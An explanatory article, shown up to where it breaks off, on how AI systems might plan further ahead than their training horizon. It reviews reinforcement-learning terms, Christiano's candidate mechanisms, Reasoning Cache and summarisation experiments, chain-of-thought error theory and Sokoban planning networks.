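# How an AI Could Plan Further Ahead Than It Was Trained To: Mechanisms and Evidence

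## What it means to plan further ahead than training required

An AI system plans further ahead than its training required when its present choices depend on consequences more distant than any it was scored on in training. Developers train most systems on short tasks because they give results quickly and developers can run more of them with the same computing power. The work people would like to hand over is often much longer, such as running a company or a research programme. So it matters whether a system trained only on short tasks can choose well when the results arrive months later, and which part of the system would make that possible.

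### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. Most of the difficulty arises because the reward may come long after the action that led to it.

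An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow. The return usually discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and a reward 2,000 steps away counts for about two billionths. Discounting can therefore leave distant rewards with almost no effect on training, even when the task is long.

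A value estimate is a prediction of the total future reward from a given situation. When a shopkeeper spends $500 on stock before a holiday weekend, the immediate reward is negative, but the full shelves have a high value. An agent with good value estimates can act for the long run without working out what will happen step by step, because each estimate already sums up the future reward in one number.

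A learned model is a network that has learned to predict what follows from an action. An agent can feed each prediction back into the model to predict the next step, and the resulting chain is called a rollout, a term also used for a chain of real steps. Predicted rollouts let an agent try out actions before it takes any. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a greedy policy, which takes whichever action scores best right now. Suppose a shop has one box of a popular product left. A greedy agent sells it today for $40. An agent that looks ahead keeps it for a regular customer who will come next week and spend $300 if the product is in stock. Wang and colleagues prove that for any scoring rule that ranks one action above another, there are environments in which the greedy agent earns nothing and a better path earns an arbitrarily large reward.

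Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use its written reasoning as scratch paper. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

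A developer might train an agent on business tasks that last at most an hour, such as haggling with a supplier or repricing a shelf. The developer scores the result when each task ends, then starts a fresh one. After training, the developer gives the agent a shop to run for a year.

Something close to this already happens. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs put an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office around the middle of 2025, and that AI-run stores and cafes followed within a year. Andon Labs also built a simulated version, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, in which an agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a full simulated year while dealing with failed deliveries and refund requests. The agent's score is the money it holds at the end.

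The training horizon is the longest stretch of behaviour that the system produced and was scored on during training. Researchers may measure it in steps, tokens or time. For the imagined shop agent, it is one hour.

The planning horizon is how far into the future the consequences that influence a present choice extend. If the agent turns down a cheap bulk order in September because cash will be short in January, its planning horizon is at least four months. Consequences that an agent describes but doesn't act on don't count, since it might write a sensible paragraph about January and then place the order anyway.

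Execution length is the number of steps a system carries out in one task, whether or not it foresaw them. A slide in Petersson's 2026 talk (*AI Engineer World's Fair 2026*) lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown. Spread over a year, 2,000 turns come to five or six a day. An agent that reorders each morning whatever sold the day before can run all year with a planning horizon of about a day, and it might make decent money. A good closing balance is therefore weak evidence of foresight. Conversely, a single step, such as signing a ten-year lease, can require planning years ahead.

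*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that current models are noticeably better at using the latest observation to choose the next action than at projecting several actions ahead while respecting constraints that only take effect later.

The reasoning budget is the number of tokens or internal computation steps that a system may use before it acts or answers. A system can use a larger budget to look further ahead or to compare immediate payoffs more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues treat ordinary written reasoning as a greedy policy. This is a strong assumption, since a model can write out an imagined future. It is harder to establish whether that imagined future affects the model's choice. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the board game four-in-a-row. A rule that ignored everything after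 the first move predicted the models' choices better than a rule that used the whole written look-ahead. Their analysis covers only models whose full reasoning text was accessible, which excluded proprietary models such as GPT-5.

The wider literature adds to the confusion by using "horizon" in other senses. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions the task requires, which makes it a property of the task rather than of whoever attempts it. The "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR made popular is the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that an AI agent completes at a fixed success rate such as 50%. A time horizon of sixteen hours does not mean that the agent worked for sixteen hours, let alone that it foresaw anything sixteen hours away.

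A model's context length, the number of tokens it can take in at once, also doesn't show how far ahead it plans. An agent with a short context can run a shop for a year if software summarises each day's trading, though the summaries may leave out something that later proves important.

### What human evolution shows, and what it leaves out

People often argue from human evolution that a system can plan further ahead than its training required. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left surviving offspring. It did not select for retirement planning, yet people save for retirement decades away, and engineers design nuclear waste stores to last thousands of years. A process that selects for one outcome can evidently produce a planner that cares about much later ones.

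The argument is fair proof that this is possible, though weaker than it first looks. Selection acted on people's whole lives and on their children's lives, so a thirty-year plan like the pension falls within the span it covered and is weaker evidence than the waste store. Long before farming, people also had to think months ahead about where to live and hunt.

Developers also can't wait as long for feedback as evolution can. The short online note *long term planning is hard but maybe not super hard* argues that short-term feedback is typically "all anyone who isn’t an evolution has time for", and that something simpler than long-term planning will usually satisfy it. For example, the shop agent could earn full marks on every one-hour task without representing next month at all.

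Other writers reject the comparison more broadly. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to causes specific to evolution, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for AI development. Both essays are about an abrupt jump in AI capabilities rather than planning, but their objection applies to planning too. Natural selection shaped genes, and the genes built a brain that could learn long plans from decades of experience and other people's advice, whereas training adjusts a neural network directly. Humans may be able to plan decades ahead because of something in this process that AI training lacks.

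Even someone who fully accepts the analogy can't learn from it which component the planner reuses over longer spans, when that reuse succeeds, or when it breaks down. A more concrete proposal, which an engineer could build and test, is that the shop agent takes a model that predicts sales one day ahead and applies it 365 times in a row. The reused component is the one-day predictor, and the reuse works as long as the errors stay small enough for the agent to rank its options correctly. It fails once the forecast has drifted so far that the agent can't tell a good stock order from a ruinous one.

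### Christiano's list of candidates

The first explicit list of such proposals seems to be a reply that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote to Richard Ngo in 2021. They were arguing about what AI systems would pursue after training on tasks with quick feedback. Christiano thought that many ways of reasoning could stretch from, say, 100 days to 10,000, and gave examples:

- Acquire money and other flexible resources now, and leave tomorrow's decisions to tomorrow. The shop agent builds up cash and goodwill, which will be useful whatever the year brings.
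- Take a predictor that works over short spans and apply it for more steps. If the predictor holds up, many ways of choosing actions will hold up with it.
- Reason deductively about which actions are good over the longer span. Deduction seems to carry over well from one messy set of facts to a very different one.
- Abstract to longer time scales. A system that has learned to group seconds into minutes, and so on up to planning over weeks, might use the same procedure to group weeks into months and months into years.
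- Train over longer and longer horizons (3 seconds, then 30 seconds, then 5 minutes). Methods that do not extend will fail along the way, and training will gradually remove them.

Later in the exchange Christiano added another, which was to train a model to predict its own judgment one minute from now. Each judgment is then trained towards a slightly later and better-informed one, so information about a distant outcome can reach earlier judgments a minute at a time. In reinforcement learning this is called temporal-difference learning. Bootstrapping is the term for training an estimate towards a target that includes the system's own later estimate.

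The entries differ in kind. Acquiring flexible resources takes hardly any foresight, so an agent that plans only an hour ahead could acquire money that stays useful all year. Training over growing horizons selects among planning methods rather than being one itself. Developers now use something like it. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for very long tasks, trained by reinforcement learning in stages with progressively longer time limits. The list also leaves out reliability. An agent that makes fewer mistakes per step can complete more steps, and so work for longer, without planning any further ahead.

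Christiano did not claim the list was complete, and he expected that most methods that extend to longer horizons would be hard to describe neatly. Ngo objected that a year-long task is often a different task, not just a longer version of a short one. Christiano considered it one of the "pretty wide open empirical questions" whether a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes will also predict well over 1,000.

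### What counts as evidence

An experiment helps answer these questions to the extent that the experimenters know the training horizon, test the system beyond it, and isolate the cause of any success.

To tell whether a system plans further ahead than its training required, we need to know its training horizon, because it may have practised at the longer length. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes training a model on long episodes from using short episodes to create a model that optimises over long time horizons. Only the second requires extrapolation, and outsiders can rarely tell which applies to a commercial language model. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, whose author draws on experience at METR, says that models were "probably" trained on tasks far shorter than the sixteen-hour tasks people might now give them. This is an informed guess, and with staged training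 like KLong's, a guess that was right for one model may be wrong for its successor.

To test whether an agent plans beyond its training horizon, a task must make the best early action depend on something that happens late. In the shop example, an order placed in September must be able to ruin the shop's results in January. A long task is not enough, because an agent can do ten one-hour jobs in a row with a one-hour plan. METR tries to ensure that the ten-hour tasks in its suite don't split trivially into ten one-hour tasks, which is a weaker requirement.

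Isolating the cause is usually the hardest part. An agent consists of a model plus a harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and restarts it after failures. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. If the shop agent survives the year because its harness saves a summary every evening, the model's foresight may not have changed. A good experiment therefore varies one thing and holds the rest fixed.

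In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) construct tasks that share the same decision rules and reasoning structure but differ in how many actions success requires. They find that models trained on shorter versions carry over better to longer ones, and they call this "horizon generalization". An older term, "length generalization", refers to success on sequences longer than any in training (*h1*, 2025). Neither term implies foresight, and because the tasks of Kim and colleagues require the same reasoning at every length, they seem better suited to measuring how long a model can keep going than how far ahead it looks.

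Language models also introduce a confound that is absent from networks trained from scratch on a maze or a board game. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of human text. Each prediction covers only one token, but the text includes business plans, memoirs, military histories and accounts of failed shops, which describe events that run over years. The shop agent's one-hour training horizon is therefore misleading for the agent as a whole, because it describes only the reinforcement learning. When the agent keeps cash in reserve for the winter, it may be extending a skill from its one-hour tasks, or it may be reproducing advice that shopkeepers have written down.

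Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks that people have written little about. Chen and colleagues picked four-in-a-row partly because chess and Go appear so often in training text that a model might play them from memory. Training a network from scratch removes the confound altogether, but the networks researchers can afford to train this way tend to be small, and their results may not carry over to the large models that people would put in charge of a shop. *h1* notes a related, unresolved dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only draws out more reliably those it gained in pretraining.

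The shop's owner may not care which it is, as long as the bills get paid in January, but the two kinds of agent fail under different conditions. An agent that relies on remembered plans is likely to struggle when its situation resembles nothing anyone has written about, perhaps in the first week. One that extends a short-range skill can do well in an unfamiliar business at first, then fail later as small errors accumulate.

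## Repeating a learned reasoning step in written reasoning

The simplest way to extend a short-range skill is to repeat it. Suppose a model has learned in training to improve a page of partial work by checking the last result, fixing a mistake or adding the next deduction. If x is the problem and s(t) is the state of the work after t rounds, the model computes s(t+1) = f(x, s(t)), where f is the learned operation and stays the same in every round. The formula doesn't limit the number of rounds, so a user could run a hundred even if training covered only ten.

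Rounds 11 to 100 help only if three conditions hold. The work must still resemble the inputs the model learned f on, because neural networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar input. Each round must improve the work on average, so that corrections outpace new mistakes. The model must also keep going past round 10.

*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to show why repeating a step can help. A system guesses answers one after another. Each guess is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the system always recognises a correct answer. The probability that all k guesses are wrong is p^k. With p at 0.9, ten guesses all fail 35% of the time, and forty all fail 1.5% of the time. The system gets no better at guessing, so the improvement comes from making more guesses. It also depends on the perfect check, because a system that can't recognise a correct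 answer has no reason to prefer its fortieth guess to its first.

### Why a token limit works against repetition

Developers usually train reasoning models by letting them write up to a maximum number of tokens and then scoring the final answer. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rewards only attempts that finish in time. Under a limit of 16,000 tokens, an attempt that would have reached the right answer at token 17,000 gets no reward, just like a wrong one. Training therefore favours finishing before the limit, and the model keeps this habit when a user later raises the limit.

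Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, can take in 262,144 tokens. Wu and colleagues gave it problems from the November 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, and it finished 99% of its attempts within 16,000 tokens. Developers rarely publish the length limit used in training, so Wu and colleagues infer from this result that it was about 16,000 tokens. A user who allows this model 200,000 tokens will still mostly get answers of 16,000 tokens or fewer.

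When a model does continue past the limit, its output often becomes repetitive. At token 30,000, it is reading 30,000 tokens of its own earlier text, a kind of input it never saw in training.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. They gave a small reasoning model 64 unrelated multiplications to solve in order, each a three-digit number times a two-digit number. Later problems were no harder than earlier ones, but accuracy fell steadily to below 5% on the last problems. The overall score was 47%, with answers the model never reached counted as wrong. When Cao and Xie instead stopped the model every 2,048 tokens and had it continue from only the question and the last 256 tokens it had written, the overall score rose to 74%. Evidently the model could still multiply,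 and its own earlier text had been lowering its accuracy.

Setlur and colleagues measured how much ordinary reasoning models gain from a larger token budget. They tested several open models on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times the models' training budgets. The models did almost no better with 32,000 tokens than with 16,000.

### Training a model to keep checking

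Setlur and colleagues argue that extrapolation requires an operation that is useful to repeat, and their main candidate is checking. One of the two tasks they compared was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Checking an equation takes one line of arithmetic, while finding one takes a search, and the base model was much better at checking. After reinforcement learning with budgets of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, the model kept improving when given 8 to 16 times its training budget.

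The other task was multiplication of long numbers, where the same base model rarely checked its work. Here sixteen times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%. The authors then fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications that included checks of the intermediate results, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The model's answers grew longer and it extrapolated. Because the model and the task stayed the same, this comparison is good evidence that the checking caused the extrapolation.

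Training on failed attempts also helps to lengthen the reasoning. When a model gives a wrong answer, reinforcement learning lowers the probability of the tokens in that attempt, including the token that ended it. Other tokens then become more likely. In a model that can check its work, much of the probability goes to continuations such as "Wait", followed by another check. In an experiment without the updates from failed attempts, the number of checks and the length of the answers levelled off. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone does not have this effect, since it teaches the model to end where the examples end.

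The token budget used in training could be too small or too large. A model trained on easy problems with 4,000 tokens learned to stop early, and did no better with 32,000 tokens than with 8,000. A model trained with 16,000 tokens did worse than one trained with 8,000 when both were given 16,000, because the learning signal from very long attempts is noisy. Training on hard problems with a short budget also taught models to stop early. The authors therefore trained first on easy problems with 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with 16,000.

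This recipe raised the score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025, and from 22.2% to 24.7% on that year's HMMT. The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its longest training budget, which is a real but modest extrapolation. According to Wu and colleagues, methods of this kind typically level off at three or four times the training budget. In all of them, the model writes a single document that keeps growing, so its input eventually stops resembling anything from training.

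### Reasoning Cache

Wu and colleagues get around this by changing how the model writes. Reasoning Cache works in rounds:

1. The model reads the problem and the current summary, which is empty at first, and reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It reads the problem, this new reasoning and the old summary, and writes an updated summary of at most 2,048 tokens. In practice this is one or two paragraphs about the approaches it tried and what it concluded.
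3. The software discards the reasoning.
4. The next round starts from the problem and the new summary.

Twelve rounds give the model 192,000 tokens of reasoning and 32 rounds give it 512,000, but its context never holds more than about 18,000 tokens of its own text. Its input in the thirtieth round is therefore much like its input in the second. The model can't end the process early, because the software starts another round even after it has given an answer. The method also uses less compute than one long pass. In a standard language model, the compute needed for each new token grows with the amount of text before it, so for the same total length, T short rounds need roughly 1/T as much compute.

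The loop relies on a problem being easier for the model to solve from a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch. Wu and colleagues categorized how the model used its summaries. It most often verified the earlier result, and next most often tried a different approach. It rarely ignored the summary and started over.

To train a model for the loop, Wu and colleagues ran three rounds on each problem, picked two of the resulting summaries, had the model write eight attempts from each, and rewarded the attempts that reached the right answer. This table gives their reported results for HMMT 2025, all from models with four billion parameters.

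| Model | How it reasons | Token budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | One pass | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| Base model after ordinary reinforcement learning | One pass | 32,000 | 48.3% |
| Base model | Reasoning Cache | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| Base model after ordinary reinforcement learning | Reasoning Cache | 192,000 | 60.2% |
| Specialised reasoning model (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | One pass | 81,000 | 62.5% |
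| Model trained with Reasoning Cache | Reasoning Cache | 192,000 | 66.3% |
| Model trained with Reasoning Cache | Reasoning Cache | 512,000 | Nearly 70% |

The main result is a rise in score from 40% at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% at 512,000. The untrained base model also scores 40%, so the thirty-point gain seems to combine the effects of training and extra length. At 192,000 tokens, the loop alone adds 17 points to the base model's score, and training for the loop adds about 10 more. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of training steps and a 32,000-token limit raises the score inside the loop to only 60.2%. Practice at reasoning from summaries therefore adds about six points beyond the gain from reinforcement learning alone.

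The advantage doesn't hold on AIME 2025, where the specialised reasoning model scored 81.3% in one pass, against 74.9% for the model trained with Reasoning Cache. Wu and colleagues put more weight on HMMT and two other recent benchmarks because the AIME problems are more likely to have leaked into training data. Larger models now score near the top on both competitions, so these figures are useful for comparing budgets and training methods but don't measure what AI can do in mathematics.

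The content of the summaries affects accuracy considerably. Accuracy was lowest when summaries contained only the answer, rose with more detail, and peaked with summaries of two paragraphs or more. Passing on the whole reasoning text instead of a summary lowered accuracy. Shortening each round from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000 the software cut off nearly half of the attempts and accuracy dropped, apparently because too little had happened in each round to produce a useful summary.

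A cruder way to force more reasoning is to add "Wait, let me continue thinking" each time the model stops. With this method, the model scored only 46.7% on HMMT. After the first few prompts it rarely changed its answer, and later it mostly repeated itself.

To test whether the loop does more than make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, Wu and colleagues collected problems that the base model had failed in 256 independent attempts. They then ran the loop sixteen times per problem, for 256,000 tokens each time. The base model solved 20% of the problems in at least one run, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Sixteen runs of sixteen rounds come to 256 passes, the same as the number of independent attempts, which makes the comparison fairer.

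But selection explains part of the 20%. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in a fresh batch of 256. The set probably included some problems like this. The gap between the base model and the trained one is harder to explain this way, since both were tested on the same problems.

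### How far past its training the model went

Wu and colleagues describe their model as reasoning over lengths more than ten times those it saw in training, which is true if training length means the 16,000 tokens of a single scored attempt. But the model also practised on later rounds, through a replay buffer. During the first pass through the training problems, the software stores every summary. On later passes it draws a stored summary, runs three more rounds from there and stores the new summaries. The deepest round the model has practised on can therefore move three rounds further with each pass. After four passes it may have seen summaries from round twelve, the depth of the 192,000-token test.

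This practice matters most at high token counts, where the claim of extrapolation is strongest. On AIME 2025, the second stage of training added 9.4 points at 192,000 tokens with the buffer and about 4 points without it. At 16,000 tokens, the same stage with the buffer added 2.7 points.

The training horizon therefore depends on whether we measure it by the rewards or by the situations in which the model practised. It stayed at 16,000 tokens by the first measure, because no attempt earned a reward for anything that happened after it ended, but the practice situations came from much further along. That practice can't explain the 17-point gain of the base model, which was tested before this training, though Alibaba may have already trained it on similar loops.

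A later system gives some reason to think that practice at a given depth matters. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used Reasoning Cache to train a four-billion-parameter model to write proofs for olympiad problems. In a single pass, it did about as well as a version trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning. Over repeated rounds, the model trained with Reasoning Cache did better, and its lead was largest within the first three rounds, the number used in its training.

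The final QED-Nano model earned 40% of the marks on a proof benchmark in one pass and 44% after three rounds of Reasoning Cache. It reached 57% with a different procedure, which used about two million tokens per problem to write several proofs in parallel and repeatedly merge them. Part of that gain comes from having more attempts to choose from rather than from longer reasoning.

Qu and colleagues also saw a model write far beyond its training length without making progress. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on proofs by a much larger model, none longer than 45,000 tokens. After this fine-tuning, it often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when its proof was wrong, repeating itself or wandering until it reached its token limit.

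Cao and Xie offer a cleaner test of extrapolation. They leave the reasoning model unchanged and train only a separate summariser, on the first 4,096 tokens of reasoning and a single summary. To score a summary, they first let the reasoning model continue several times from the full text and record what it writes. They then measure how much less likely those same continuations become when the model sees the summary instead. For each recorded token y the difference is

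log P(y | summary) − log P(y | full text).

A summary that preserved everything the next stretch of reasoning needs would score zero, and worse summaries score below zero. With this score alone, the summariser learns to copy the last few lines, because they best predict the next few words. The method therefore gives more weight to tokens that are hard to predict from the last few lines alone. It does not require correct answers.

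In use, the summariser runs repeatedly, although it was never trained on reasoning that itself began from a summary. This is repetition beyond training in a stricter sense than with Reasoning Cache. At 128,000 tokens, the combination scored 10 points higher than uninterrupted reasoning on three years of AIME problems, and the gap had widened as the budget grew. The evidence is slightly weaker because part of the widening comes from the decline of uninterrupted reasoning, and because the reasoning model's developers had trained it on texts far longer than 4,096 tokens.

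### What to carry into the next round

In the multiplication test, summaries helped when they kept track of which problems were finished. An untrained summariser scored 73%, no better than copying the last 256 tokens (74%). Cao and Xie's summariser, trained on the same kind of task, reached 82%, and a hand-written rule that stated which problems were finished and which one came next reached 87.5%. The trained summariser recorded the finished problems in 90% of its summaries, compared with 52% for the untrained one. An untrained summary might instead present the current multiplication as the whole task, and the reasoning model would then solve it and stop.

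In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't use summaries. As the model writes, the method keeps the original prompt and the last few thousand tokens and drops everything in between. They argue that intermediate work quickly loses its value. After adding 42 and 84, for example, a model needs only the answer, 126. They report better results than with summaries for the same thinking time, and warn that models struggle to preserve important information through many summaries in a row.

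Wu and colleagues found the opposite when they tested a related method that carries over only the end of the previous text. Its score levelled off near that of a single pass, while Reasoning Cache kept improving. The two results only partly conflict, because Muennighoff and colleagues measure accuracy against time in seconds and attribute their advantage to generating more tokens in the same time, not to better tokens. The related method that Wu and colleagues tested also stops once the model gives an answer, whereas Reasoning Cache has the model go back and check it.

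The right way to keep context probably depends on whether the task will need information from long ago. Suppose the shop agent reads in September that a supplier will drop any customer who misses a payment. A window of recent text loses that warning within a day or two. A summary may keep it until January, if the summariser identifies it as important. Commercial models face the same risk. Muennighoff and colleagues list Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 among those that summarise their own context, which is called compaction.

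Wu and colleagues expect Reasoning Cache to do poorly when the model must search through a large number of possibilities, because the only useful summary is then a list of everything it has tried, which won't fit in two paragraphs. They also acknowledge that their training rewards each round only for its own answer, so the model has no reason to spend a round gathering material that will help three rounds later. A system trained this way may never plan its own reasoning, even if it reasons for half a million tokens.

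### Theories of when more steps help

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, work out how errors grow with the number of steps. In their setting, one predictor handles all T steps of a task, and each step adds k tokens to the written state. The final answer can only be wrong if some step is wrong, so the expected error on the whole task is at most a constant times k times the sum of the errors on the individual steps.

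The predictor has to learn the steps from data, with n examples of each of the T types. Because it is the same predictor throughout, all nT examples help to train it, and the average error that comes from having limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nT). Adding this up over T steps gives

T × 1/√(nT) = √(T/n).

Going from 4 steps to 16 therefore doubles this part of the error, whereas analyzing each step separately would have given a fourfold increase. To keep this part of the error constant, a developer needs to increase n in proportion to T.

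The square-root growth applies only to the error that more data would remove. If the best available predictor still fails on 1% of steps, the summed error grows in proportion to T, and Liang and colleagues construct tasks in which the actual error does too. The bound also requires training examples of every type of step, including the last. When the training inputs differ from those the model will meet, each step adds a term to the bound for the mismatch. For a model that trained on three steps and must now take nine, the theorem guarantees little unless steps four to nine resemble the first three.

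Their experiments support this. They trained a model to apply chains of three operations, such as reversing or rotating, to short strings of symbols. Writing out each step made the model much better at reusing these operations in longer chains. It solved 99.3% of three-step problems and 79% of nine-step problems with written steps, compared with 76% and 5% without them.

Still, if the model had stayed as reliable as it was on three-step problems, it would have solved about 98% of the nine-step problems (0.993 cubed), so each step must have become less reliable in the longer chains. Later research on long tasks examines this kind of decline in detail. Accuracy on seven-step problems also fell from 85% to 68% in a variant where the model left part of the state unwritten, no longer restating the remaining operations and the current string.

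Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, study a case simple enough to solve exactly. A model has to estimate D hidden numbers from L examples in its prompt. It starts from zero and refines its estimate repeatedly, using an update rule it learned from M training tasks. If w is the true list of numbers and ŵ(t) is the estimate after t steps, the remaining error is

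w − ŵ(t) = B^t w,

where the matrix B depends on both the learned rule and the examples in the prompt. Every step multiplies the error by the same B. With a single hidden number and B equal to 0.8, ten steps leave 11% of the error. With B equal to 1.1, ten steps make it 2.6 times as large. With many hidden numbers, some parts of the error can shrink while others grow.

Repeating the step produces distinct phases, depending on the number of training tasks and examples. With enough training tasks and more examples than hidden numbers, the error falls exponentially towards zero. With enough tasks but fewer examples than hidden numbers, it falls and then levels off above zero, which the paper calls saturation. With too few training tasks, the learned rule is slightly wrong, and repeating it first reduces the error and then amplifies it, which the paper calls overthinking. Exactly at the threshold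 between improvement and overthinking, the error still falls, but more slowly, as a power of the number of steps.

In the overthinking phase, reasoning steps help up to a point and then do harm. The best number of steps is inversely proportional to how far M/D, the number of training tasks per hidden number, falls below the threshold. Better training therefore makes longer reasoning worthwhile, and once M/D crosses the threshold, further steps no longer do harm. Small neural networks with the attention mechanism of real language models showed the same broad pattern.

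Estimating hidden numbers is very different from reasoning in written English, where a model can notice a mistake and change its approach. In both cases, though, a longer run can give disappointing results for two reasons. The model may perform the repeated step imperfectly, which calls for better training or stopping earlier. Or it may lack information, which has to be provided because repeating the step won't produce it.

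### When deduction over more steps is foresight over more time

Christiano listed deduction as one of several ways a system might extend its planning from 100 days to 10,000, a prospect that worried him. The experiments support part of this idea by showing that models can learn to apply rules of inference over many more lines than their training examples contained. Such a rule works the same way on the hundredth line of an argument as on the first.

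But a longer argument doesn't have to reach further into the future. The answer to an HMMT problem doesn't change over time, so a model can reason about it for 512,000 tokens without looking ahead in time at all. The 64 multiplications are an even clearer example, since no answer affects the next one.

Deduction becomes foresight when the steps of the argument follow the steps of the future and the reasoner already has the facts it needs. Suppose a landlord offers the shop agent a ten-year lease at $4,000 a month, with the rent rising 8% each year. The agent can work out the rent one year at a time:

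4,000 × 1.08^9 ≈ 8,000.

If an agent calculates that a shop would pay twice as much rent in the tenth year of a lease, and turns the lease down for that reason, its planning horizon is ten years, even if every task in its training lasted an hour. The calculation has to affect the decision, though. In the four-in-a-row study by Chen and colleagues, models wrote out future moves that had little influence on the move they chose.

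Puzzles with fixed rules resemble the lease. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. Cao and Xie included Sokoban in their tests, and their method beat uninterrupted reasoning there as it did in every other setting they report. This is the closest their evidence comes to foresight, though they trained the Sokoban summariser on the same difficulty levels they tested. (Some networks play Sokoban better when given extra steps to think without writing anything, which is a separate mechanism.)

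Most business decisions lack such fixed rules. The shop agent may want to know whether customers will still buy its bestselling drink in three years. It can reason that they will if tastes don't change, the supplier survives, no rival undercuts the price, and so on. Each premise may be likely, but a conclusion deduced from them carries the doubt in all of them. If an argument needs 100 independent premises, each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. More rounds of checking can catch a faulty inference, but they can't make an uncertain premise more certain.

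Sometimes a decision depends on a fact the agent can't learn by reasoning. If a competitor has quietly rented the empty unit across the street, the agent could reason for half a million tokens and still not know. It would do better to ask the letting agency.

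## Looking ahead inside a network, without written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing gets more computation by producing more text, but some networks can get it by running the same layers again on their internal state. Researchers have found what looks like a planning procedure in a few game-playing networks, although training rewarded only good play. If running that procedure for longer produces a longer plan, a system could use it as another way to plan beyond its training horizon.

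### Fixed and repeatable depth

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once. If each layer could lengthen a planned route by one square, a fifteen-layer network could plan fifteen squares ahead. Running it again wouldn't extend the route, because a second pass over the same input gives the same result.

A recurrent network repeatedly updates an internal state, a long list of numbers, using the same weights each time, so it can run for 15 or 150 rounds on the same picture of a board. This is the same kind of loop as repeated written reasoning, but with numbers instead of text, and it works under similar conditions.

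One layer can work on many parts of a route at the same time, and a later layer can join them. A fixed number of layers still limits how many steps a network can look ahead, but that limit can be much higher than the number of layers. Most language models are feed-forward networks that make one pass per token, so they get more passes only by writing more tokens.

### The Sokoban network

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 levels, each a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes. Finishing a level earned 10 points, putting a box on a target earned 1, and each step carried a small penalty. An attempt lasted at most 120 steps. The networks had no simulator for trying out moves and no built-in search, so they had to learn everything from the rewards.

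The best design was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its layers stores a small set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them from the numbers at nearby squares, using the same weights everywhere. DRC(3,3), the version that later researchers studied most, has three layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. The stored numbers also carry over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished plan.

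After training, Guez and colleagues forced the network to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the board stayed the same while the network's internal state kept updating. They tested this on medium-difficulty levels, selected because a smaller trained DRC had failed to solve them in ten attempts. Waiting raised the success rate by about 5%. Recurrence alone was not enough to produce this gain, since a recurrent network that did not store its state square by square showed no such improvement.

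The DRC also handled more boxes than it was trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for a version with one layer and one round per move.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Playing better after a wait suggests that a network is planning, but doesn't prove it. Later researchers used linear probes to look for the plan itself. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

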